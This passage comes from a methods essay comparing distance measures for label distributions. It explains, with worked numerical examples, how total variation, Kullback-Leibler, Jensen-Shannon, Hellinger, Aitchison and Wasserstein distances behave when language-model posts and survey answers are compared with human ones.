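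| Optimism only | 10 | 10 |
| None | 20 | 0 |

The distances between the two corpora's prevalences and between their pooled shares are all zero. Yet only 20 posts in each corpus could be paired with a post in the other that has the same label set. Readers would notice the difference, because much of the first corpus expresses contempt, with anger and disgust in the same post, while posts in the second express anger or disgust but never both.

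No published comparison of partisan posts appears to have tested for this, but Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found the same kind of failure in survey answers. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey many times, and Libovický treated each run as one respondent. Two of the three measures treated each question separately. The third, the self-correlation distance, computes how strongly the answers to every pair of questions correlate, such as whether respondents who want a bigger role for religion also want mothers of young children to stay at home, and then compares the model's correlations with the human ones.

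The best match on the first two measures came from a Mistral model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Its average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of other Western countries are:

| Distance from American respondents | Mistral | Llama 3 | Between human populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 0.022 | 0.059 | 0.009–0.069 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.26 | 1.47 | 0.07–0.44 |
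| Self-correlation distance | 1.62 | 1.29 | 0.64–0.95 |

On the third measure, Mistral was further from Americans than any two of the human populations were from each other. It was also further from Americans than Llama 3 was, even though Llama 3 matched them much less well on individual questions. Mistral's answers were too strongly correlated with each other. Across all models and set-ups, a better match on individual questions tended, if anything, to come with a worse match on the correlations. Libovický concludes that measures that treat answers independently overestimate how well models match people.

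Part of the excess neatness may come from the set-up. The model answered all the questions in one conversation, so it could keep its answers consistent with earlier ones. The runs also had no personal details to make them differ as real respondents do. But adding partisan personas could easily make the problem worse. A model told to be a conservative may include every conservative trait in every post, so that its angry posts always appeal to authority and purity too, while real conservatives mention one or two at a time.

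Comparing full label sets would detect this, but it needs a lot of data. Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani (2022), in *Multi-Label Quantification*, point out that each set has fewer examples than its individual labels. With eleven emotions and 2,000 generated tweets, there is on average less than one tweet per possible set, so two samples from the same source would differ considerably by chance.

Pairs of labels are a workable compromise, since eleven emotions form only 55 pairs. Researchers can compare how often two labels co-occur with how often they would by chance. Chen and colleagues did this with normalised pointwise mutual information, which runs from −1 for labels that never occur together, through 0 for chance, to 1 for labels that always do. In their images, disgust and fear scored 0.31, while excitement and fear scored −0.19. In the two invented corpora above, anger and disgust would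 score 0.76 in the first and −1 in the second, although the prevalence of each label is the same in both.

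## The distances, computed on one example

Researchers who compare models' opinions with people's have not settled on one distance. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, lists studies that used correlation, Euclidean distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance and Wasserstein distance. These measures answer slightly different questions, and some fail on data that others handle easily. To show how they differ, here are the label shares from the running example, with p for the conservatives and q for the model that writes as a conservative:

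| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conservatives (p) | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Steered model (q) | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| Model minus conservatives | −0.167 | −0.133 | −0.067 | +0.367 |

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. In this example it is (0.167 + 0.133 + 0.067 + 0.367) / 2, or about 0.37, so about 37% of the model's labels would have to change for its shares to match the conservatives'. Halving corrects for counting each misplaced label twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus.

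The total variation distance also measures how easy it is to tell the corpora apart from a single label. If someone picks one of the two corpora by tossing a coin and draws a label from it at random, the best strategy for guessing the corpus is to answer "the model" for optimism and "conservatives" for every other label. This guess is correct 68% of the time, which is 50% plus half of the distance.

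In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to predict how Americans had answered 59 poll questions about the economy, each with four options. Its average total variation distance was 0.142, so on average it assigned about 14 in 100 respondents to the wrong answer. Predicting 25% for every option would have given 0.271.

The measure is easy to explain and still works when a category's share is zero. Its weakness is that it treats a percentage point the same in rare and common categories. If a model doubles a rare emotion from 1% to 2% of labels, the distance barely changes, even though the error is large for someone who studies that emotion.

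### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the sum over labels of p × log(p/q). With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.47 bits for the example. The most compact code for the model's labels uses short symbols for common labels and long ones for rare labels. Recording the conservatives' labels with that code takes an average of 0.47 bits more per label than with a code designed for conservatives.

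Swapping the two corpora gives a higher figure, 0.69, because the model's main fault is too much optimism. Conservatives rarely express optimism, so a code designed for them has a long symbol for it. Kullback-Leibler divergence gives most weight to what the first corpus expresses and the second lacks, so a paper that reports it without the order is hard to interpret.

The measure makes sense when one distribution is the truth and the other approximates it, but less so for comparing liberals with conservatives, since neither group is the reference. It also has no upper limit, and zeros can make it infinite.

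### Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

Jianhua Lin introduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence in 1991. It avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2, and then averaging the two Kullback-Leibler divergences. Here is the full calculation, in bits:

| | p | q | m | p × log₂(p/m) | q × log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.134 | −0.104 |
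| Disgust | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.107 | −0.083 |
| Fear | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.054 | −0.042 |
| Optimism | 0.083 | 0.450 | 0.267 | −0.140 | 0.340 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.155 | 0.111 |

The divergence is (0.155 + 0.111) / 2, or 0.133 bits. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root, 0.365.

dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a page in the manual of a software library, explains the divergence with two urns of coloured balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, and the divergence is the amount of information that the colour gives about which urn it came from. Identifying one of two equally likely urns takes exactly one bit. A single label from the example gives 0.13 of that bit. If the corpora had no labels in common, one label would settle the matter and the divergence would be 1.

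Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, proved that the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. The divergence itself does not satisfy the inequality. If one corpus contains only anger, another only optimism and a third equal parts of both, the first two are 1 bit apart, but each is only 0.31 bits from the third, so the detour is 0.62 bits. With the square roots, the direct route is 1 and the detour is 1.12.

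The triangle inequality is useful when researchers compare three corpora. Here, the Jensen-Shannon distance between real liberals' text and conservatives' text is 0.13, and the distance between the model's text and conservatives' text is 0.37. The distance between the model's text and liberals' text must therefore be between 0.24 and 0.50, and it is 0.27. This reasoning doesn't work with divergences because they don't generally satisfy the triangle inequality.

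### Hellinger, chi-square and cosine

The Hellinger distance is the square root of 1 − Σ√(p × q), where Σ sums over the labels. In the example, the sum is 0.904 and the distance is 0.31. Like the Jensen-Shannon distance, it runs from 0 to 1, satisfies the triangle inequality and is defined when p or q is zero.

Both are much more sensitive to rare labels than total variation is. A label that goes from 0% to 1% of the total adds about 200 times as much to the squared Hellinger distance as one that goes from 50% to 51%. This sensitivity is useful if the rare labels are reliable, but if they are mostly false positives, the classifier's mistakes strongly affect the result.

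The chi-square distance squares each difference and divides it by the share in a reference corpus. With conservatives as the reference, the distance is 1.76, and optimism alone contributes 1.61 because its large difference is divided by a small share. With the model as the reference, the distance is 0.54.

The chi-square statistic used in significance tests also multiplies the distance by the sample size. The same model shares would give a statistic of 352 with 200 labels and 3,520 with 2,000. Partly for this reason, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare simulated survey answers with real ones in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. An earlier study of the same kind had used chi-square.

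Endres and Schindelin's expansion implies that when two distributions are close, their Jensen-Shannon divergence, in natural logarithms, is about one eighth of their chi-square distance. Between liberals and conservatives, this approximation gives 0.015, and the true value is 0.012. For the steered model, it gives 0.22 and the true value is 0.09, so it is too inaccurate to use for gaps of that size.

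Cosine similarity treats each corpus as an arrow with one coordinate per label and measures the angle between the arrows. The model's arrow is about 45 degrees from the conservatives', which gives a similarity of 0.71 and a cosine distance of 0.29. Like a comparison of shares, cosine similarity ignores the total number of labels. The common labels largely determine each arrow's direction, so errors on rare labels barely affect the result. Cosine is popular because programmers already use it to compare texts as vectors, but that is a weak reason to use it on label frequencies.

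### The Aitchison distance

In the 1980s, the statistician John Aitchison developed methods for data that are shares of a whole, such as the minerals in a rock. He worried that shares depend on what the researcher chose to measure. A laboratory that tests for five minerals and one that tests for eight will report different shares for the same rock, but the ratio of quartz to feldspar will be the same in both reports. *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis* quotes his requirement that a scientist who has the full list of parts and one who has only some of them should draw the same conclusions about the parts they have in common.

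Emotion labels raise the same problem, since extra optimistic posts lower anger's share but leave the ratio of anger to disgust unchanged. The Aitchison distance therefore compares only ratios. In the form that Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026), in *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data*, give, the steps are:

1. For each pair of labels, take the logarithm of their ratio in each corpus.
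2. Subtract one logarithm from the other and square the result.
3. Add the squares over all pairs, divide by the number of labels, and take the square root.

The four emotions in the example form six pairs. Anger, disgust and fear are in the ratio 5:4:2 for both conservatives and the model, so the three pairs among them add nothing to the distance. Conservatives have 5 anger labels for each optimism label and the model has 0.56, a ninefold difference. The ratios of disgust to optimism and fear to optimism also differ ninefold. The distance is the square root of 3 × (ln 9)² / 4, or 1.90.

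The Aitchison distance has the advantage that it stays the same when a classifier misses the same share of a label in both corpora, provided there are no false positives. If a classifier found 80% of the anger and 50% of the disgust in both corpora, every other measure described so far would change. The Aitchison distance would not, because multiplying a label's frequency by the same factor in both corpora does not affect the difference between the log-ratios. False positives do change the distance, which falls from 1.90 to 1.15 with the error rates used earlier (80% of true cases found and 10% of the rest wrongly labelled).

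It has serious drawbacks, though. It has no upper limit, and the rarest and least reliable labels can dominate it, because a label that goes from 0.1% to 0.4% changes the ratios as much as one that goes from 10% to 40%. The problem is worse with real counts, since a model that happens to write two fearful posts instead of one doubles every ratio that involves fear.

Statisticians also disagree about whether Aitchison's requirements are binding. *A Jensen-Shannon divergence based k-NN algorithm for missing value imputation* (Tsagris, Stewart and Alenazi, 2026) reports Scealy and Welsh's 2014 objection that Aitchison's followers took the requirements from the properties of log-ratio methods and then used them to prove that only log-ratio methods were valid. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) takes the milder view that methods need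 only come close to meeting the main requirement.

Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, offer a more useful test, which is whether the set of shares is complete. A set is complete if its parts are mutually exclusive and no further part could be added, like the activities that fill a 24-hour day. They argue that shares in a complete set are meaningful on their own and that ratios are optional. They count survey answers from a fixed list as complete, and by the same reasoning the stance labels favour, neutral and against are complete too. Lists of emotions are not complete, because another classifier could add gratitude or pride, so Aitchison's worry applies to emotion shares, though not to prevalences.

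### All the results together

| Measure on label shares | Steered model and conservatives | Liberals and conservatives | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.367 | 0.125 | 0 to 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler, conservatives first (bits) | 0.473 | 0.065 | 0 to infinity |
| Kullback-Leibler, conservatives second (bits) | 0.690 | 0.073 | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.133 | 0.017 | 0 to 1 |
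| Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.365 | 0.130 | 0 to 1 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.310 | 0.109 | 0 to 1 |
| Chi-square, conservatives as reference | 1.760 | 0.119 | 0 to infinity |
| Cosine distance | 0.291 | 0.026 | 0 to 1 |
| Aitchison distance | 1.903 | 0.745 | 0 to infinity |

The total variation and Jensen-Shannon distances are almost equal in this example only by coincidence. The numbers in a column are on different scales, so the Aitchison distance of 1.90 in the last row doesn't indicate a bigger gap than the other distances do.

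### Reporting the divergence as the distance

The steered model's Jensen-Shannon score is 0.13 as a divergence and 0.37 as a distance. The alignment score in He and colleagues is one minus the distance, which gives 0.63. Using the divergence by mistake would give 0.87 and make the model look like a fairly good match. The model is 2.8 times as far from conservatives as liberals are when measured by the distance, but 7.9 times as far when measured by the divergence.

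The abbreviation JSD makes the mistake easy. For Chapala and colleagues it means the divergence in bits. Elle uses it for the distance, with a footnote to warn readers. For Tsagris and colleagues it means twice the divergence, in natural logarithms. The metric that Endres and Schindelin studied is the square root of that doubled quantity, so their paper does not support the claim that its maximum is 1. On the example, these conventions give:

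| Convention | Score for the steered model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in bits (Chapala and colleagues) | 0.13 | 1 |
| Doubled divergence, natural logarithms (Tsagris and colleagues) | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| Distance, natural logarithms (SciPy's default) | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Distance, scaled to a maximum of 1 (Elle) | 0.37 | 1 |
| Square root of the doubled divergence, natural logarithms (Endres and Schindelin) | 0.43 | 1.18 |

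Sometimes a second measure shows whether a paper reported the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Jensen-Shannon distance. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models' answers with surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The paper calls its score a divergence in the text but uses "distance" in the caption of a chart of the same scores. For Gemma 3 answering Sri Lankan questions in Sinhala, the score was 0.32 and the Hellinger distance was 0.47. The score must be a divergence, because a Jensen-Shannon distance is never smaller than the Hellinger distance with base-2 logarithms, and never less than 83% of it (here, 0.39) with natural ones.

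Converting published averages is also risky. Suppose a model's distances on two topics are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.30. The divergences are the squares of these distances, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, and the square root of 0.13 is 0.36. Chapala and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.090 for GPT-4.1-mini over ten survey questions. From that figure, a reader can tell only that the average distance was at most 0.30. Calculating the average distance requires taking the square root for each topic before averaging.

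### Mixing logarithm bases

Changing from base 2 to natural logarithms multiplies the Jensen-Shannon divergence by ln 2, about 0.69, and the distance by the square root of that, about 0.83. Two corpora with no labels in common are then 0.83 apart instead of 1. A study that reports 0.30 in natural logarithms and one that reports 0.37 in base 2 may have found the same gap.

SciPy's jensenshannon function uses natural logarithms unless the user specifies another base, and the choice of base changes the distance. Elle's alignment score divides every distance by its largest possible value, which gives the same result in any base. Total variation and Hellinger distances don't depend on the base because they use no logarithms.

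To find out what an unfamiliar function returns, give it the lists [1, 0] and [0.5, 0.5]:

| Result | What the function computes |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | Distance, base 2 |
| 0.46 | Distance, natural logarithms |
| 0.31 | Divergence, base 2 |
| 0.22 | Divergence, natural logarithms |
| 0.43 | Doubled divergence, natural logarithms |

### Comparing scores over different numbers of labels

A distance over four emotions is not on the same scale as a distance over eleven emotions, even if both use the same formula and have a maximum of 1.

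Adding labels on which the corpora agree makes the distance smaller. Suppose the classifier also detected surprise and found it in 30% of the posts in each corpus. The total variation distance between the model and the conservatives would fall from 0.37 to 0.31, and the Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.37 to 0.33, even though the model had not improved.

Merging labels can hide differences. If researchers merge anger, disgust and fear into one negative label, the Jensen-Shannon distance between liberals and conservatives falls from 0.13 to 0.11, because the two groups differ in which negative emotions they express. The model's distance from the conservatives stays at 0.37, because the three emotions occur in the same ratio in both corpora. The model therefore looks worse relative to the partisan baseline. Its Aitchison distance from the conservatives falls from 1.90 to 1.55, despite the identical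 ratios.

For the same reason, comparing a model's emotional distance over eleven labels with its moral distance over ten does not show whether it matches real emotional or moral language more closely. Two studies with different label lists can be compared only after recomputing the distances in both on the labels they share, or on merged labels that mean the same thing in each.

### When a label never appears

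Rare labels often have a count of zero in a sample. Suppose the model's 2,000 posts include 500 angry, 400 disgusted and 900 optimistic ones, but no fearful ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence with conservatives first is infinite, because a sixth of the conservatives' labels are fear and the formula divides by the model's zero. With the model first, the fear term is zero and the divergence is exactly 1 bit. The Aitchison distance is undefined, since zero has no logarithm. The chi-square distance fails only if the zero is in the reference corpus.

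The usual repair is smoothing, which means adding a small constant to every count. The trouble is that the constant then largely determines the result:

| Constant added to each of the model's counts | Kullback-Leibler, conservatives first (bits) | Aitchison distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Undefined | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 5.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 6.09 | 0.47 |
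| 0.01 | 2.70 | 9.38 | 0.47 |
| 0.000001 | 4.92 | 17.28 | 0.47 |

For these two measures, adding a smaller constant does more harm, because it makes the missing label look more extreme, and the distance grows without limit as the constant shrinks. Programmers often add a tiny constant to stop the software from crashing, in the mistaken belief that a smaller number does less harm.

The Jensen-Shannon distance hardly changes because it compares the zero with the average of the two corpora, which is above zero whenever either corpus has the label. Tsagris and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence for their method partly because it accepts zeros. Total variation, Hellinger and cosine accept them too. *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) traces the problem with zeros to Aitchison's requirement that conclusions shouldn't depend on which parts are included,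 a requirement that rules out zeros from the start.

Statisticians distinguish a true absence from a value too small to detect, and Tang and colleagues recommend treating the two differently. Training may have stopped a model from writing fearful posts at all, or the model may write one in 5,000. If none of 2,000 independent posts is fearful, the true prevalence could still be as high as about 0.15%. A researcher with a language model can generate 20,000 more posts to check for rare ones. If smoothing is unavoidable, the report should state the smoothing constant and give the result for a second one.

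### Distances that need no normalising

Two simple measures work directly on prevalences.

The mean absolute difference in prevalence is the easiest distance to explain, and readers can check it from a published table. The steered model's prevalences differ from the conservatives' by 25, 20, 10 and 35 percentage points, an average of 22.5 points.

The alternative is to treat each label as a yes-or-no question and average the labels' Jensen-Shannon divergences. Let H(x) be −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability x. If a label has prevalences r and s, with average m, its divergence is H(m) − [H(r) + H(s)]/2. For anger, r is 0.50, s is 0.25 and m is 0.375, so the divergence is 0.954 − (1 + 0.811)/2, or 0.049 bits.

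| Compared with real conservatives | Mean absolute difference | Average yes-or-no divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Real liberals | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| Steered model | 0.225 | 0.054 |
| Half-as-emotional model | 0.150 | 0.026 |

The model with half the emotion matches the conservatives' shares exactly, but it is twice as far from them as liberals are by the first measure and almost four times as far by the second.

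The two measures weight rare labels differently. A fall from 50% to 45% and one from 10% to 5% both count as five points in the mean absolute difference. The yes-or-no divergence is nearly four times as large for the second, which halves the label's frequency. Researchers who care about rare labels may prefer the divergence, as long as the classifier detects those labels well enough.

The average yes-or-no divergence looks small beside the divergence between shares because it reaches 1 only if every label is on all the posts in one corpus and on none in the other. The yes-or-no value of 0.054 is therefore not comparable with the 0.133 for shares. Both measures also depend on the list of labels. If the classifier had seven more emotions and the model matched conservatives on all of them, the mean absolute difference would drop from 22.5 points to 8.2. Publishing the difference for each label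 beside the average helps prevent misunderstanding.

### Distances between label sets

Each post has one set of labels, so the shares of posts with each set form a distribution, and any of the measures for shares will work on it. But total variation counts all mismatches between sets equally. Suppose every human post shows both anger and disgust. A model whose posts show only anger and a model whose posts show only optimism would both be at the maximum distance of 1, though the first gets one of the two labels right.

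A better distance counts how many labels differ. Changing a post's labels from anger and disgust to anger alone removes one label, so the distance is 1. Changing them from anger and disgust to optimism alone removes two labels and adds one, so the distance is 3. The distance between two corpora is the smallest average number of labels per post that must be added or removed to turn one corpus into the other, which is a Wasserstein distance.

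The two invented corpora with identical prevalences show how it works. In each corpus, 10 of the 100 posts show only anger and 10 show only optimism, and these can stay as they are. The other 80 have to change:

| Posts | Label set in the first corpus | Label set in the second corpus | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Anger and disgust | Anger | 1 |
| 20 | Fear | Disgust and fear | 1 |
| 20 | None | Disgust | 1 |

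The total is 80 labels, so the distance is 0.80 labels per post. No plan has a lower total, because 80 posts have to change and each change adds at least 1.

This distance can never be less than the sum of the absolute differences in prevalence, because adding or removing a label on one post changes that label's count by one. For the steered model and the conservatives, that minimum is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.90 labels per post. If the actual label sets gave a distance of 1.30, the remaining 0.40 would come from how the model combines emotions, not from how often it expresses them.

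Computing the distance requires the label set of every post. With dozens of sets, the best plan is no longer obvious by eye, but standard optimisation software finds it. Every replacement of one emotion by another counts equally, so swapping anger for disgust adds as much to the distance as swapping anger for optimism.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Kind of label | Measure | Reason |
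|---|---|---|---|
| What fraction of texts would need a different stance? | One label per text, no order | Total variation distance | The result is that fraction, and zeros cause no trouble |
| How far apart are the stances on a scale from for to against? | One label per text, ordered | Wasserstein distance | A move to a neighbouring position costs less than a move across the scale |
| Does the model express each emotion as often as people do? | Several labels per text | Mean absolute difference in prevalence | It needs no normalising and is in percentage points |
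| The same, when rare labels matter | Several labels per text | Average yes-or-no Jensen-Shannon divergence | Halving a rare label counts for more than a small change in a common one |
| Is the balance between emotions right, whatever their total? | Label shares | Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | It is symmetric, has a maximum of 1 and accepts zeros |
| Are the ratios between common labels right? | Label shares, none near zero | Aitchison distance | Other labels and equal detection rates do not affect the ratios |
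| Does the model combine labels as people do? | Label sets | Wasserstein distance, at a cost of one per differing label | Near misses cost less than complete mismatches |
| How well does the model's distribution predict the human one? | Shares or single labels, no zeros | Kullback-Leibler divergence, humans first | It treats the human distribution as the truth |

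## Ordered stances and related emotions

The standard distances between label shares treat every pair of labels as equally different. Stances, however, have an order, because a post in favour of something is further from a post against it than a neutral post is. Here are the stances in an invented set of real posts and in the posts of two models:

| | Favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
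| Real posts | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In every 100 posts, both models write 30 fewer opposing posts than the real set contains. Model A replaces them with neutral posts and Model B with supporting posts. The total variation distance from the real posts is 0.3 for both models, even though Model B's error is much worse in a simulated debate.

The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.28 for A and 0.32 for B. B's is higher because the measure is sensitive to rare labels, and favour is rarer than neutral in the real posts. The order of the stances does not affect the distance. If 20% of the real posts were in favour and 10% neutral, the same two errors would give 0.32 for A and 0.28 for B, so B would look better even though it switches sides.

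### The Wasserstein distance for stance

The Wasserstein distance charges for how far each post has to move. With the categories in order, it can be computed from cumulative frequencies. Let F₁ be the fraction of real posts in the first category, F₂ the fraction in the first two, and so on, and let G₁, G₂ and so on be the same for the model. With K categories:

W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F₍K−1₎ − G₍K−1₎|

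The sum stops at K − 1 because both cumulative frequencies reach 1 at the last category.

| | Favour | Favour or neutral | W | W divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.1 | 0.3 | | |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.30 |

The last column divides the distance by the number of steps on the scale, so the result runs from 0 to 1. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (Bunse, Moreo and colleagues, 2023) recommends this because the undivided distance tends to grow with the number of categories. The paper's formula also allows unequal steps, by multiplying each term by the distance between the two neighbouring categories and dividing by the sum of those distances. A researcher might decide, for instance, that going from mild support to neutrality matters more than going from full support to mild support.

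Santurkar and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein distance to the study of language models' opinions. In their example, everyone answers a question with "A great deal". The total variation distance is 1 for both a model that always answers "A fair amount" and one that always answers "Not at all". With four options, the normalised Wasserstein distances are 0.33 and 1, respectively.

The measure penalises neutrality only lightly, though. On a three-point scale, a model that is always neutral is at most 0.5 from any group. Suppose that 45% of real posts are in favour, 10% are neutral and 45% are against. An always-neutral model scores 0.45 and an always-against model scores 0.50, so the neutral model scores as slightly closer to the real posts, even though 90% of them take a side. Total variation gives 0.90 for the neutral model and 0.55 for the always-against model.

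A model can choose the middle of a scale far more often than the people it imitates. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had models play respondents from the World Values Survey and rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10. The Polish model Bielik, playing such a man, answered 5 about 90% of the time. A model that answered only 5 could never have a normalised distance above 0.56, so Bielik's distance of 0.365 is worse than it looks. Publishing the frequency of each stance beside the distance makes this failure easy to see.

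### When neutral is not a midpoint

The calculation assumes that a neutral post lies halfway between favour and against. This is reasonable for many survey answers, because a person who picks a middle option has at least read the question and answered it. Santurkar and colleagues place options such as "About the same" at the average of the other options, but they leave refusals out of the distance and compare them separately.

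For posts, however, many labelling schemes also use "neutral" for off-topic and unclear texts. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) notes that a message from a politically aligned channel can be neutral if it only describes an event or quotes the other side. Such a message has no position on the scale, not even halfway between the two sides.

What the neutral posts contain can change the result a great deal. For Model A:

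| What the neutral posts are | Posts left out | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced or undecided in both corpora | None | 0.15 |
| News headlines in both corpora | All neutral posts | 0.08 |
| Headlines among people, balanced posts from the model | The human neutral posts | 0.25 |

The third case is quite plausible, since people share a lot of news and models tend to present both sides. The usual calculation would then make the model look much better than it is.

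The best solution is to use one label for texts that weigh both sides or express indecision and another for texts with no detectable stance. The first group stays at the midpoint of the scale. The researcher removes the second group, rescales the remaining frequencies to sum to one, and reports the fraction removed from each corpus. If the classifier has only one neutral label, the researcher can hand-check a random sample of neutral texts from each corpus to estimate the proportion of each type.

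Wasserstein distance does have an advantage when the classifier is unsure about neutral posts. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Jev mainly at telling favour from against, so a larger share of their errors than of Jev's involve the neutral label. Each of those errors moves a post by one step, and Wasserstein distance weights it half as much as a switch between favour and against.

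### How recent studies divide the work

*On Variants of Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence* (2022) argues that total variation and Jensen-Shannon should never be used for ordered categories. Most recent opinion studies avoid them for survey scales. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used the normalised Wasserstein distance on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5's answers were the closest to those of real populations, at an average distance of 0.14. Grief-Albert and colleagues report both total variation and Wasserstein.

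Elle uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones, dividing each by its maximum. This is sensible, but the two sets of scores are still not on the same scale. In the example above, Model A scores 0.15 on one measure and 0.28 on the other.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, average the two measures. They had a good reason to doubt Wasserstein alone, because only about 40% of their 158 survey questions had clearly ordered answers. One asked what is best for a woman who wants to become a top executive, and the existing coding put having children early, waiting, and not having any at 1, 2 and 3. When the models answered in free text, the distances from human answers were:

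| | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.249 | 0.508 | 0.379 |
| Llama 8B | 0.272 | 0.475 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.271 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

Mistral is clearly closer to people than Llama on Wasserstein but clearly further away on Jensen-Shannon. Averaging the two measures gives a near tie, which hides this disagreement, the most interesting result in the table. The average is also unbalanced, since Jensen-Shannon supplies about two-thirds of it. The two measures don't cover the same answers either, because only Jensen-Shannon counts refusals.

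Averaging doesn't solve the original problem either. Half of the score ignores the order of the answers even when they have one, and the other half assumes an order even when they don't. The averages for Models A and B are 0.21 and 0.31, so switching sides no longer looks twice as bad as hedging. It is better to choose the measure for each question, as Elle does. Merzlyakova and colleagues do publish both components, so readers can ignore the average.

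The usual formula divides each distance by the number of options minus one. This makes every distance half as large as it should be when a hedging option lies between two others, because the scale then has three options but only one full step from end to end. Merzlyakova and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the range of the scale.

### Weighting emotions by their place on a wheel

Emotions have no single order, but some are more alike than others, and a model that writes joyful posts where people write loving ones has made a smaller error than one that writes sad posts. He and colleagues tried to account for this with the wheel of emotions proposed by the psychologist Robert Plutchik, which arranges eight basic emotions in a circle with opposites facing each other. They placed the other three emotions on their list between neighbours. Measured around the circle, their angles are:

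| Emotion | Angle | Emotion | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0° | Sadness | 180° |
| Love | 22.5° | Disgust | 225° |
| Trust | 45° | Anger | 270° |
| Fear | 90° | Anticipation | 315° |
| Surprise | 135° | Optimism | 337.5° |
| Pessimism | 157.5° | | |

The proximity of two emotions depends on the difference between their angles:

proximity = |1 − difference / 180°|

It is 1 for identical emotions, 0.5 for a quarter turn and 0 for opposites. Joy and love are 22.5° apart, so their proximity is 0.875. Calculating this for every pair gives a matrix with 11 rows and 11 columns, of which this is a part:

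| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Optimism | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Fear | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Joy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Optimism | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Sadness | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

He and colleagues multiplied each corpus's emotion distribution by this matrix before computing the Jensen-Shannon distance. Each emotion's value is therefore its own frequency plus every other emotion's frequency weighted by how close the two emotions are.

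A corpus of pure joy and a corpus of pure sadness have no emotions in common, so the Jensen-Shannon distance between them is 1. After the multiplication, the joyful corpus has values of 1 for joy, 0.875 each for love and optimism, 0.5 each for anger and fear, and so on down to 0 for sadness. These values sum to 5.875, and those of the sad corpus sum to 5.125. Rescaling each set to sum to 1 gives each corpus between 8% and 10% anger and an equal share of fear, although neither corpus originally contained either emotion. The distance between them falls to about 0.61.

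After weighting, the largest possible distance is about 0.62, between pure optimism and pure pessimism, so an alignment score of one minus the distance can't fall below about 0.38. The weighting compresses distances even more in the middle of the range. For the four emotions in the running example, it reduces the distance between the steered model and conservatives from 0.37 to 0.09, which raises the model's alignment from 0.63 to 0.91 even though its posts are unchanged.

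Weighted and unweighted scores therefore can't be compared. He and colleagues weighted the partisan baseline too, so their comparison of models with that baseline is at least consistent. But weighting shrinks some distances more than others. Before weighting, the steered model is 2.8 times as far from conservatives as liberals are, and after weighting it is about twice as far.

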